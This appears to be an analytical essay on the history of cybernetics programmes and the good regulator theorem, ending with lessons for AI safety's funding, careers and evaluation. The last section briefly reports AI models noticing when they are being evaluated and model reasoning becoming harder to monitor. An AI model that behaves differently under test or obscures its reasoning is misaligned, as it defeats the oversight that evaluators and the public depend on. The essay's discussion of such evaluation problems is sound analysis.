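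Brunel's Institute of Cybernetics also gave research students a taught course. The syllabus, reproduced in the Cybernetics Society's *Brunel PhD* (2003), started with the meaning of the word "cybernetics" and the history of the idea, then moved on to information theory, automata and "conceivable, feasible and naturally occurring organisms". It was close to the general science that Wiener and Ashby had wanted. By February 2003 the course was no longer running. Pask had died in 1996 and George a year later, so Brunel fits the idea that such programmes end with their founders. Reading fits it much less well, because cybernetics continued there for decades after Fellgett retired.

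### Tübingen and Prague

The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, grew out of research on beetles. In the 1950s the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein and the physicist Werner Reichardt wanted to know how an insect tells which way its surroundings are moving. They fixed a beetle in place inside a striped cylinder and gave it a lightweight straw globe to hold in its feet. As the beetle walked, the globe turned beneath it and brought it to one fork after another. The beetle's choices of left or right showed which way it was trying to turn. Beetles tended to turn in the direction the stripes were moving.

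Hassenstein and Reichardt explained this with a simple calculation on two neighbouring points of the eye, A and B. Let a change to brighter count as +1 and a change to darker as −1. The model delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the signal then arriving from B. It does the same with A and B exchanged, and subtracts the second product from the first. If A changes first and B a moment later, only the first product matters:

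| Change at A | Later change at B | Product | Direction of turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter (+1) | Brighter (+1) | +1 | From A towards B |
| Darker (−1) | Darker (−1) | +1 | From A towards B |
| Brighter (+1) | Darker (−1) | −1 | From B towards A |

The last row is surprising because the change still travels from A to B, but the beetle should turn the other way, as if it had seen the opposite movement. The beetles did turn that way. Multiplying the two signals explains this result, but adding them would not.

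Physiologists could test this kind of cybernetics, which gave the group in Tübingen a standard for good work. The Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes funded mostly by Germany's federal and state governments, gave Reichardt a research group in 1958 and made it an institute in 1968. The institute trains doctoral students but does not have to recruit undergraduates.

After Reichardt died in 1992, the Max Planck Society appointed new directors, who shifted the institute's research from insects to human perception, brain imaging and, for a time, machine learning. Peter Dayan, a current director, studies how brains learn from reward. All of this falls within what Wiener meant by control and communication in the animal, but without "cybernetics" in its name, the institute would probably be taken for a neuroscience institute.

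The Department of Cybernetics at the Czech Technical University in Prague, a public university, has followed a similar course in engineering. It belongs to the faculty of electrical engineering, and its staff work mainly on robotics, computer vision and artificial intelligence. Students can take bachelor's and master's degrees in cybernetics and robotics. Vladimír Mařík, who led the department for many years, left in 2013 to direct a new university institute that also has cybernetics in its name.

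The name "cybernetics" is less of a handicap for a Czech department than it would be for an American one. Peters notes that the Russian word *kibernetika* is still nearly a synonym for the study of computing, and the Czech word has kept a similar technical sense. Students in Prague who choose cybernetics expect to learn about control systems and robots, and the companies that hire them expect them to know these subjects.

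### The school at the Australian National University

The newest of these units, the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, returned to a broad idea of the subject. Its founder, Genevieve Bell, is an anthropologist who had worked for the chip maker Intel. The school dates its founding to January 2021, though it officially launched on 29 November 2022, according to OpenGov Asia. In *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, Bell said she hoped the school would encourage governments to think about whole systems when they make policy. She was then also interim dean of the college that contained the school, and the college had just added cybernetics to its name.

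The school teaches a Master of Applied Cybernetics and takes doctoral students, but it has no undergraduate degree of its own. In 2025 it had 28 academic staff and 15 doctoral students, according to *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article in the student newspaper *Woroni*. The staff also teach the master's students, whom these figures leave out. The newspaper presented the numbers as extravagant, but later apologized for failing to put its claims about staffing and scholarships in context, and added that the school had suffered substantial budget cuts.

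By then the whole university was cutting costs under a plan called Renew ANU. As vice-chancellor since January 2024, Bell was in charge of it. Under the plan, the university turned the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics into a College of Systems and Society, as ANU's *VC's staff update* had proposed. The School of Cybernetics kept its name and status.

It also escaped the harshest measures. Several parts of the university went through formal restructuring, which could bring compulsory redundancies, but the new college was to meet its 2025 savings target through "vacancy management, retirements and attrition", according to ANU's *FAQs*. Defenders of sociology, which stood to be weakened, resented that a newcomer, cybernetics, had its own school. Bell resigned as vice-chancellor in September 2025 after months of staff protests.

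The school lost a powerful supporter but stayed open. In December 2025 the ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) announced that the master's degree had passed a thorough review and won accreditation for another five years. The school chose which of the review's comments to quote, and all were favourable, including "Absolutely exemplary". Accreditation allows the university to keep teaching the degree until about 2030, but doesn't oblige it to replace staff who leave. If the college saves money by leaving posts empty, the school could shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

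### American programmes and their founders

American universities created a few cybernetics programmes, but Umpleby wrote that they usually did not survive the retirement or death of their founders. He did not list them, so his claim is hard to check, though the laboratory at Illinois fits it. In a 2015 paper, he wrote that the United States no longer had any academic programme covering the broad field, which loosely fits the earlier claim. He added that Americans used to write most of the articles in cybernetics journals, but that most authors now came from Europe or China.

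The University of California, Los Angeles, is a partial exception. For decades it offered an undergraduate major in cybernetics, built up and led by Joseph DiStefano, an engineer who modelled hormones and other biological systems. The university renamed the major computational and systems biology, and students still take it. Umpleby's statement about the broad field remains true because the major now covers a narrower subject.

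His wording suggests that the founders' energy kept the programmes alive, and no doubt it often did. But a founder's retirement also forces a university to decide whether to pay for a replacement. Closing a programme saves very little while its tenured founder is still teaching, but once he has gone, the dean can give the post to a larger department that has been asking for one. Reichardt's death brought the same decision in Tübingen, but the Max Planck Society had money set aside for directors and had long been in the habit of appointing them.

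### Survivors and casualties

The cases differ in subject and teaching, and in what became of them:

| Unit | Main subject | Teaching | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiev institute | Computing and automation | Specialist and research training | Survives under the same name |
| Reading | Control engineering and robotics | Undergraduate and master's degrees | Degree and parent school closed |
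| Brunel | Cybernetics in general | Research students | Course ended by 2003 |
| Tübingen | Perception and the brain | Doctoral students | Survives under the same name |
| Prague | Robotics, vision and AI | Bachelor's to doctoral degrees | Survives under the same name |
| ANU | Technology and society | Master's and doctoral degrees | Survives with budget cuts |
| Los Angeles | Biological modelling | Undergraduate major | Survives under a new name |

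Seven cases are too few to settle anything, and surviving programmes are easier to find than those that left no trace. Still, these cases count against the common-sense explanation that public money determined which units survived, since every unit in the table had it, including the two that ended. The form of the funding mattered more. Kiev and Tübingen belonged to research organizations that paid for institutes directly, while Reading depended on attracting students each year and failed to do so.

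Undergraduate teaching doesn't explain which units survived either. Two of the three units that offered it have survived, and so have three of the four that did not. The University of Reading shows why. A degree protects a department only if enough people apply for it, and a degree with few applicants makes the department an obvious place to cut. A degree programme alone would therefore not have been enough for American cyberneticians, who would also have had to persuade 18-year-olds to choose it over computer science.

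Institutions with a narrower subject have lasted somewhat better. Five of the seven concentrated on computing, engineering or biology, and four of those five still exist. Of the two broad ones, Brunel's has ended and the ANU school is only a few years old. The Soviet council, the broadest body of all, survives only as a remnant. Outsiders could judge narrower work more easily, for example by checking it against a beetle's turns or seeing whether a robot did what its makers promised. Graduates also had a recognizable occupation.

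The units that narrowed their subject are weak evidence that universities would fund the general science that Wiener named. Elsewhere, departments of neuroscience, robotics or computing do most of the same work. Concentrating on such a subject also makes a department easier to divide. When Reading closed its school, it could move the computer scientists into one department and some of the engineers into another, and nobody was left whose work was simply cybernetics.

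## Whether cybernetics failed or dissolved into other fields

Much of the work at Reading carried on in other departments after the university closed the school. People who think cybernetics succeeded say the whole field similarly dissolved into computing, engineering and social science, which took its ideas and no longer needed its name. This is hard to check because people in almost every science now talk about feedback and information. It is easier to check whether a later field took over a particular result.

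### Decline and descent

Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment* traces the rise and fall of the word "cybernetics". According to Stephan's review, which has the same title, Wiener's book had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, and in the 1950s foundations favoured proposals that mentioned cybernetics. After that decade, engineers and computer scientists mostly stopped using the word for their own work. By the mid-1970s people talked about information instead, and by the 1980s most of the early cyberneticians had died or gone back to their old disciplines.

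Umpleby agrees that the movement broke up, and suspects it never really came together because its members never agreed on fundamentals. But he also traces four lines of work that came out of it. The cybernetics of Turing and von Neumann became computer science and AI, and Wiener's became part of electrical engineering. McCulloch's became second-order cybernetics, while Bateson and Mead's continued in the social sciences, including family therapy and sociology.

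Umpleby gives cybernetics too much credit in his first line. Turing described his universal computing machine in 1936, before cybernetics existed, and McCarthy chose the name artificial intelligence partly to distance himself from Wiener. McCulloch also had a second group of successors, the builders of neural networks.

In Technology and Society's *The Next Macy Conference* (2017), Pickering thought the descendants of cybernetics were doing well under other names, in fields from robotics to psychiatry, though they had lost touch with one another. But in *Pickering's Cybernetics* (2025), he told a Cybernetics Society meeting at Loughborough University that the field still using the old name had become "a backwater". He said it now centred on Beer's management model and second-order cybernetics, and had dropped the robots and other machines that once drew crowds. He called giving cybernetics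 a regular social basis "the great unsolved problem".

Scholars of the humanities disagree just as sharply. History of Anthropology Review suggests that the Macy conferences could count as "an obdurate failure", at least in anthropology. The introduction to a journal issue, *Cybernetics and the human sciences* (2020), begins, "Cybernetics saturates the humanities."

Second-order cyberneticians can say, almost correctly, that their own work never stopped. The American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings in the late 1970s, but it remains active. *ASC Brazil 2026* (vanStralen, 2025) invited proposals for tracks at the society's conference in Ouro Preto, Brazil, in August 2026, and the society's *Speaker Series 7#3* (2026) lists monthly talks from September to November of that year. A small society can continue for decades without influencing other fields, so its survival does not show whether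 cybernetics dissolved successfully.

### Checking three later fields

It is fair to say that cybernetics dissolved into a later field if people in that field took a specific result from it, credited it and built on it, but not if they only shared its vocabulary. As Pickering points out, engineers had used feedback in steam-engine governors long before 1943, so they can't have learned it from Wiener.

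Control engineers clearly adopted Wiener's mathematics of prediction. They still use the name "Wiener filter" for a filter that separates a signal from noise with the smallest average squared error. Rudolf Kalman, whose 1960 method engineers now use in navigation, started from Wiener's version of the problem. But Wiener had finished this engineering work during the war, before he named cybernetics, and engineers could use it without his comparison between guns and nervous systems.

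The best example of cybernetics dissolving into cognitive science and AI is McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper on nerve nets. According to *Editor's Introduction*, other authors had cited it more than 18,600 times by February 2020, compared with 80 to 150 citations each for several of McCulloch's other articles. Von Neumann used the paper's idealized nerve cells in 1945 to describe the design of an electronic computer, and Rosenblatt built on them in his perceptron. When neural networks returned in the 1980s, von Foerster (1989) noted in *Preface* that the US government had set aside $300 million for them over six years. That is more than 200 times the yearly sum he had asked the National Science Foundation for in 1972, before allowing for inflation.

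Researchers in artificial life, who build simulations and robots that behave like living things, also still develop Ashby's idea of a viability boundary and cite him for it. This boundary is the edge of the region in which an organism can stay alive. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to him in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*.

The result is more mixed at the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico and the best-known home of complexity research. Umpleby says its researchers based simulation methods on the idea of self-organizing systems, which von Foerster's group had promoted around 1960, but rarely refer to cybernetics. He gives no citation counts, and as a cybernetician he might be quick to see his field as neglected.

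The institute has since given cybernetics more credit. In 2024 it finished reprinting 89 twentieth-century papers with new introductions (Santa Fe Institute, *Four-volume "Foundational Papers" project reflects on a century of complexity science*, 2024). The collection includes both founding papers of 1943 and a 1970 paper that Ashby co-wrote. In *Requisite Complexity*, his introduction to the 1970 paper, Crutchfield calls today's complex-systems research "a revival and extension of Norbert Wiener's cybernetics". But when the institute's president, David Krakauer, tracked citations across the collection, he found that the field's four pillars were entropy, evolution, dynamics and computation, not cybernetics. SFI Press (2024) quotes him as saying that everyone at the institute knows these four sets of ideas.

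An introduction written decades later is weak evidence that the institute's founders learned anything from Ashby. Crutchfield's bibliography lists better evidence, a 2017 paper he co-wrote on the thermodynamics of requisite variety. That paper names Ashby's law and extends it to physics, so at least one line of work builds directly on Ashby's.

### The good regulator theorem

Ashby's 1970 paper with Roger Conant, a graduate of von Foerster's laboratory, is a good example of how untidy this kind of inheritance can be. The Air Force helped pay for the work. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) said they had changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". They argued that anyone regulating the traffic round an airport must model it, and that a brain must model its surroundings to keep its owner alive.

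In their set-up, a system is in one of several states. The regulator makes a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Here is a small case, with letters for outcomes:

| State | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b |
| 2 | b | a | a |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator is good, in their sense, if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by Shannon's *H*. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a regulator tosses a coin between responses 1 and 2 in state 1 but always gets *a* in the other two. The outcome is then *a* five times in six and *c* one time in six, so *H* is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always uses response 1 in state 1 instead, the outcome is always *a* and *H* falls to zero.

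The proof generalizes this argument. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it can always reduce *H* by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome from each state. It might still choose at random between responses 2 and 3 in state 2, where both give *a*, but Conant and Ashby called such a regulator unnecessarily complex and ruled it out. So the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby called this rule a model, because the regulator's responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

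The proof is sound, but its conclusion is much weaker than the title. If response 3 also gave *a* in state 1, a regulator could use response 3 in every state and meet every condition of the theorem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this point and concludes that nobody could sensibly call such a regulator a model. It also borrows an example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit. This thermostat is a good regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense because the outcome never varies.

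In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) called the 1970 paper's title and summary possibly "the most misleading" he had come across in mathematics. He thinks the claim is false if "model" has its usual meaning of a reconstruction of a system from partial information. The original theorem assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth proved a modified version without that assumption.

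The theorem also fits badly with regulation by error, the idea that made cybernetics famous. Conant and Ashby called this "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method", because something has to go wrong before the regulator can act. In their example, the blood temperature of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood has cooled. They said they would mainly consider this kind of regulation, though much of what they proved would also hold for regulation by error.

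Richard Kennaway disputed that in a comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. An ordinary thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and does not measure the weather. Other readers replied that one can divide time into short steps and treat the present temperature as the state to which the thermostat responds. The theorem then holds for a single step. But it takes the probabilities of the states as given, and in a real feedback loop each correction changes the next measurement, which is how Wiener's guns came to swing back and forth.

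### New proofs for an old title

Several groups have since tried to prove something closer to what the title claims. According to Virgo and colleagues, the idea became the internal model principle in control theory in 1976. Roughly, to cancel a regular disturbance completely, a controller must contain something that generates the same pattern. For example, a device that steadies a ship against waves with a ten-second period needs a part that can oscillate every ten seconds. The mathematics is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but extensions of the principle often need strong assumptions.

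Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covered every good regulator. Suppose a heater is on only when a room is between 18 and 20 degrees and off only when it is between 19 and 21, and that this never changes. An observer can then treat "on" as a belief that the room is between 18 and 20 degrees. Virgo and colleagues proved that beliefs assigned in this way always stay consistent with what the regulator does and senses. But some of the resulting models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes.

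They stress that the observer chooses which goals and beliefs to attribute to the system, so the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator. Von Foerster had built second-order cybernetics around the observer fifty years earlier, but their paper does not cite him. It cites Maturana and Varela, though it draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the idea of taking a stance towards a system.

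AI researchers have taken a different route. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals with several steps must have learned to predict its environment. They also showed how to extract the predictions. A researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as opening a sticky door in at least 30 of 100 tries or failing to. The agent's choice reveals which it treats as more likely. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a given result, *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals, and the agent's success rate is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible, then

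error in the extracted probability ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For a door that opens half the time and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and at most about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to have learned any model.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, extended this to agents that do not know which environment they are in. If a corridor looks the same in two buildings, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, an agent that does well in both must remember something that distinguishes the buildings. They call Conant and Ashby's theorem "the classical statement" of the idea that competent agents must have learned about their environment.

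Later researchers have credited the theorem and built on its title, but they had to supply their own proofs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the spirit of the original paper inspirational but its premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". More than 1,700 works cite the theorem, and some of the writers probably relied on its title, so the citation count can make the result look more useful than it was.

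### What scattering cost

Because cybernetics scattered into other fields, nobody had the job of looking after its records. McCulloch's widow, Rook, gathered his writings into four volumes, but her publisher failed. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Volume Introduction* mentions "a mere 300" copies. Umpleby argues that without university programmes to teach the older work, people keep reinventing its main ideas. Even at the Santa Fe Institute, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complained that people are "so caught up in the present" that they forget the past.

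Reinventing an idea can be worthwhile. Richens and colleagues proved more than Ashby had, using methods that did not come from him, and a student who started with the 1970 paper might have spent months looking for a model in it. The greater loss was probably the chance to compare ideas across fields. An engineer who knew the old arguments about thermostats would have a head start in thinking about Virgo and colleagues' doorstop, but engineers no longer had a regular reason to meet the people who worked on such questions.

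The ideas mostly did better after they left cybernetics. Engineers could use Wiener's filter without accepting his views on society, and neural network researchers could get grants without defending Beer's pond. Issues in Science and Technology makes a similar point about Shannon, whose theory was easier to apply because people used it on machines built for the purpose and not on brains. Researchers in the new fields could also tell when the ideas failed. People who wanted to study control in machines, animals and societies together gained much less, because none of the new fields would fund that work.

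### The #NewMacy meetings

Pangaro, the president of the American Society for Cybernetics, is trying to bring such people together again. He defined #NewMacy in March 2020, according to his slides, *#NewMacy Tour* (Pangaro, 2025). The first meeting, that September, was about why cybernetics could not tame pandemics. Pangaro and Temizel report that three meetings in autumn 2021 dealt with the harms of AI, such as mistaken arrests and the spread of hatred on social media. A fifth, in July 2022, was about how people can become comfortable with constant change. Unlike the original invitation-only conferences, the new ones are meant to include activists and people of all ages.

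The group has produced papers, workshops and full tracks at three yearly symposia on systems and design, according to RSD Symposium's *#NewMacy*. It has also started a prize, and Laboratory for Cybernetics' *2025 #NewMacy Cybernetics Prize Winners Announced* (2026) names two joint winners, one of them a project by Fas Lebbie to give people in Africa better data about mining. These are respectable results for a small group, but they resemble the output of a design conference more than the nerve nets and filters that other fields took from the first cyberneticians.

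In his 2025 talk Pickering, like #NewMacy, named the original Macy conferences as the obvious model, but he wanted to go much further. He called for new academic units and even new universities to bring together cyberneticians, roboticists, artists, Buddhists and political theorists. He said he had tried this on a small scale and it had worked very well, but as a continuing project it had "just fizzled out". He asked the audience for suggestions. His plan would broaden the subject further, although the cybernetics institutes and departments that lasted were mostly the narrower ones.

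Pangaro at least has a university post, as director of a Laboratory for Cybernetics in Carnegie Mellon University's school of architecture. In September 2025 he opened the American Society for Cybernetics' annual series of talks with a session titled *What is a Laboratory, that Cybernetics need escape it?*, on whether a laboratory could start "a world-wide experiment". Yamin and most co-authors on the 2026 paper on memory also work at Carnegie Mellon.

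## What the history of cybernetics implies for AI safety

People often say that AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, rests on informal networks, conferences and a few funders. The same description fits American cybernetics around 1950. The two fields also share a problem, which Wiener described in *Science* in May 1960.

### Wiener's article of 1960

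In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. His main example was programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program scores each possible move by weighting factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. Between games, it finds the weights that would have best fitted its past wins and losses, then plays with those.

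Suppose the program starts with 3 points for a piece and 1 for each free move. It will capture a piece even if it loses two free moves by doing so, because 3 − 2 is 1. If past games lead it to give 2 points for a piece and 2 for each free move, the same capture scores 2 − 4, or −2, and it chooses another move. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

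Norbert Wiener thought people could in principle understand any machine they built, but perhaps not in time. If a bottle factory is set to maximize output, its owner may go bankrupt with unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. His loss depends on the daily surplus and on how long he takes to notice it. A surplus of 10,000 bottles a day adds up to about 1.8 million in six months. At ten times that rate, it would take 18 days.

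An off switch does not solve this problem, because the owner can stop the machines at any time but doesn't know that he should. Wiener compared him to a patient with tabes dorsalis, who has the strength to stand but lacks the information he needs to do so.

Wiener's more alarming example was a machine that learns to wage nuclear war. The military would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started must first check that its purpose is what they actually want, not "a colorful imitation of it".

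AI safety researchers use the word "alignment" for the task of getting a machine's purpose right. Many of them also work on monitoring, which is meant to ensure that people can still intervene. Wiener offered no method for either. He doubted that anything could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, and he rejected the "naive assumption" that people always do better by rushing ahead with new powers.

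### What others have compared

*Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, points out a strong overlap between Wiener's article and the forum's concerns. It quotes his passages on the war game and on the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has also often quoted Wiener's sentence about purpose. These comparisons are about ideas, and two fields that share a worry may still differ in their jobs and funders.

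Writers on cybernetics have drawn different lessons from its institutions. ANU's *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020) presents the Macy conferences as a model for building a subject that no single discipline could build. It credits Mead, Bateson and Wiener with creating the conferences, omitting McCulloch and Fremont-Smith. *It's cybernetics all the way down*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, gives a gloomier account of a movement that faded as its conferences dissolved and its institutional ambitions failed.

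Both can be right, because a conference may start a field without being able to sustain it. Pangaro (2025) concedes in his #NewMacy slides that "conversation alone is not enough". None of these writers discusses posts or budgets in AI safety, so any lesson about those is an inference from the two histories.

The history of AI limits how much anyone can infer from cybernetics. Symbolic AI also began with an informal meeting and a small grant, and then depended heavily on ARPA, but it became an established field. So a field can start with informal meetings and rely on a dominant sponsor and still succeed, provided the money pays for posts and students, as ARPA's did.

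### Posts and students

AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance and other non-technical questions. A language model wrote the wiki's summaries, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. The wiki lists growth of 21 to 24 per cent a year, but going from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 would take about 40 per cent a year. The likely reason is that the counting method changed, which also raised the estimates for earlier years.

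Even 400 would be a great many more people than cybernetics had in the United States, where nearly all the Macy members earned their living from something else. People in AI safety can now spend a whole career in the field and change employers several times, as five recent moves show:

| Person | Earlier employer | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Jasmine Wang | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |
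| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |

Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the leading AI companies, and Apollo Research and METR are independent organizations that test AI systems. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their careers in an open letter after OpenAI fired them in 2026. These five people all wrote publicly about their moves, so they are not a random sample. But none of them had to return to an earlier discipline, as some cyberneticians returned to physiology, and none moved to a university.

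Short fellowships bring in many of the newcomers. MATS, one of the best known, pairs them with experienced researchers for a few months. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Field Building Analysis* reports that 37 per cent of trainees across all such training go on to careers in the field, at a cost of $5,000 to $40,000 per career change. Some of these people would presumably have joined anyway, so the real cost of an extra recruit is higher. Even so, 700 career changes at $40,000 each would cost $28 million, which a field that spends at least $150 million a year can afford.

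AI safety's reliance on fellowships resembles cybernetics' reliance on the Macy conferences much less than it first appears to. The Macy Foundation offered cybernetics only meetings, where established scientists talked for two days. A fellowship gives someone at the start of a career a supervisor, a project and contacts who may be hiring.

The fellowships leave a gap because, according to the wiki's summary, training favours researchers and neglects people who run organizations or work on policy. The Biological Computer Laboratory had an extreme form of the same weakness, since it depended on von Foerster to hold it together.

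Doctoral students can study safety within machine learning, which most universities already teach. Korbak wrote his thesis on aligning language models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and Anthropic then hired him to apply the same methods. Students at von Foerster's laboratory also took their degrees in older subjects. The difference is that employers now hire people specifically for what they know about safety.

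### Who pays

The wiki estimates the field's yearly funding at $150 million to $400 million, and spending on AI capabilities at 10,000 times as much. That would mean the world spends $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year on making AI more capable, which looks far too high for research. The gap is surely large, but the ratio is unreliable.

Charities, AI companies and governments now fund AI safety work. This puts the field in a better position than the Illinois laboratory, which relied mainly on military grants and suffered when two officials left one Air Force office. The sums can also be much larger. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal. Spread evenly over four years, $200 million would add $50 million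 a year, or between an eighth and a third of the wiki's total for the whole field.

AI safety still resembles cybernetics in depending on a few sponsors. Its three kinds of patron are not independent if they all respond to the same events. If investors lost interest in AI, companies would cut staff, and politicians might decide that the danger had passed. A research group that lost its company funding could then find the other patrons cutting back as well.

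A funder also has influence without withdrawing money. Speaking only for himself, Carlsmith (2025) described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* how he was leaving the charity after nearly seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Such a move is not improper, and McCulloch's circle was just as closely connected. But in a small field, the people who award money, the people who receive it and the people whose work they judge may all be former colleagues, so outsiders can reasonably want somebody else to check the results.

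### State bodies and legal powers

Governments have begun to do some of this checking. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Union's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first enforcement requests under the AI Act. The requests concerned breaches by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, some before public release.

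The American military sometimes found cybernetics' work on feedback and prediction useful, but no law required companies to show that they understood either. A legal duty to assess AI models, by contrast, creates steady work for people who can assess them, much as airlines' need for cheaper schedules created work for operations research graduates. Laws are also harder to end than grants, because a legislature has to repeal or amend them.

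The testers' position is less secure than it sounds because they depend on companies for access to models. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that Washington had asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute, and dropped the request only in October 2026. The British government could keep paying the testers throughout, but they could not test models they did not have. Von Foerster's group, by contrast, could build its own machines but could not pay for them.

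### Standards of good work

The cyberneticians' worst weakness was that they had no shared way to tell good work from bad. Von Foerster's referees could not agree on which questions to ask. AI safety does better, at least in its technical half. Researchers publish at the same conferences as other machine learning specialists, and referees there can ask whether a method reduced a measured failure and whether another group could repeat the result.

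The hardest question in AI safety still resists this kind of checking. Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times and see no dangerous act. If the tests resemble real use, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests only about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A rate just under 0.3 per cent could still mean almost 3,000 dangerous acts a day in a system that people use a million times a day. The result may also mean very little if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently when it is not. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni was among the first to notice AI systems becoming aware that they were being evaluated. Korbak had been studying why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become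 harder to monitor.

Evaluators also have to be free to publish. *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that both OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over what their outside evaluators publish. In the same week, the companies told the British Parliament that voluntary pledges were not enough. A company may have a fair reason to hold back some details, such as instructions for an attack. But if the company under test can edit the findings, the standard is much weaker than the one Wiener and Bigelow faced when they reported that their predictor did slightly worse than a rival's.

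AI safety has reasonable standards for judging how a present model behaves under stated conditions, but nothing comparable for judging whether a system much more capable than its makers would remain safe. Researchers working on the second question may, like Ashby at the Macy conference, have to defend a theory that nobody present knows how to test.

### A name with many uses

The term "AI safety" has begun to cover more kinds of harm. Some people use it mainly for the risk of human extinction, while others include mistaken arrests and hatred on social media, which the #NewMacy meetings discussed. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes critics who think that companies talk about extinction to distract people from nearer harms. Alexander rejects this, noting that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. But the critics' suspicion shows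 that people concerned with harm from AI do not necessarily see themselves as colleagues.

Governments have added to the confusion. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The term "AI safety" is not yet well established if officials can drop it when their priorities change. However, the institute continued to test models under its new name, and its staff kept their jobs.

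In the Soviet Union, researchers in chemistry, transport and law called their work cybernetics because the name brought protection and prestige. The term "AI safety" could broaden further for similar reasons if it became the easiest label for winning grants. At present, its wide meaning probably does less harm than the wide meaning of cybernetics did, because an employer can advertise for someone to test whether a model can hack computers without settling what AI safety is.

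### Leaving or staying in the companies

Cybernetics lost students to symbolic AI, a richer field. The AI industry is richer than the field of AI safety, but its companies hire researchers to continue working on safety and offer them far more computing power than a university can. The danger is that the companies' interests gradually shape the research.

In a letter of 8 October 2026 to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work, Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that their efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that safety work sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. He did not expect governments to regulate in time. A month before the letter, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and public attention had surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic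 Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

He admitted there were real reasons to stay, above all that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting, since he wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and people. That doesn't make him wrong, but a researcher weighing the invitation should also consider whether LawZero can succeed. Critics of its design doubt that it would be as sound in practice as in theory, and fear that it will come too late to matter.

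Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reached a similar conclusion several weeks before Bengio's letter. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If he is right, replacing one company's managers with more careful people would help only a little, because the new managers would face the same rivals. He chose METR, where he could put pressure on all the companies.

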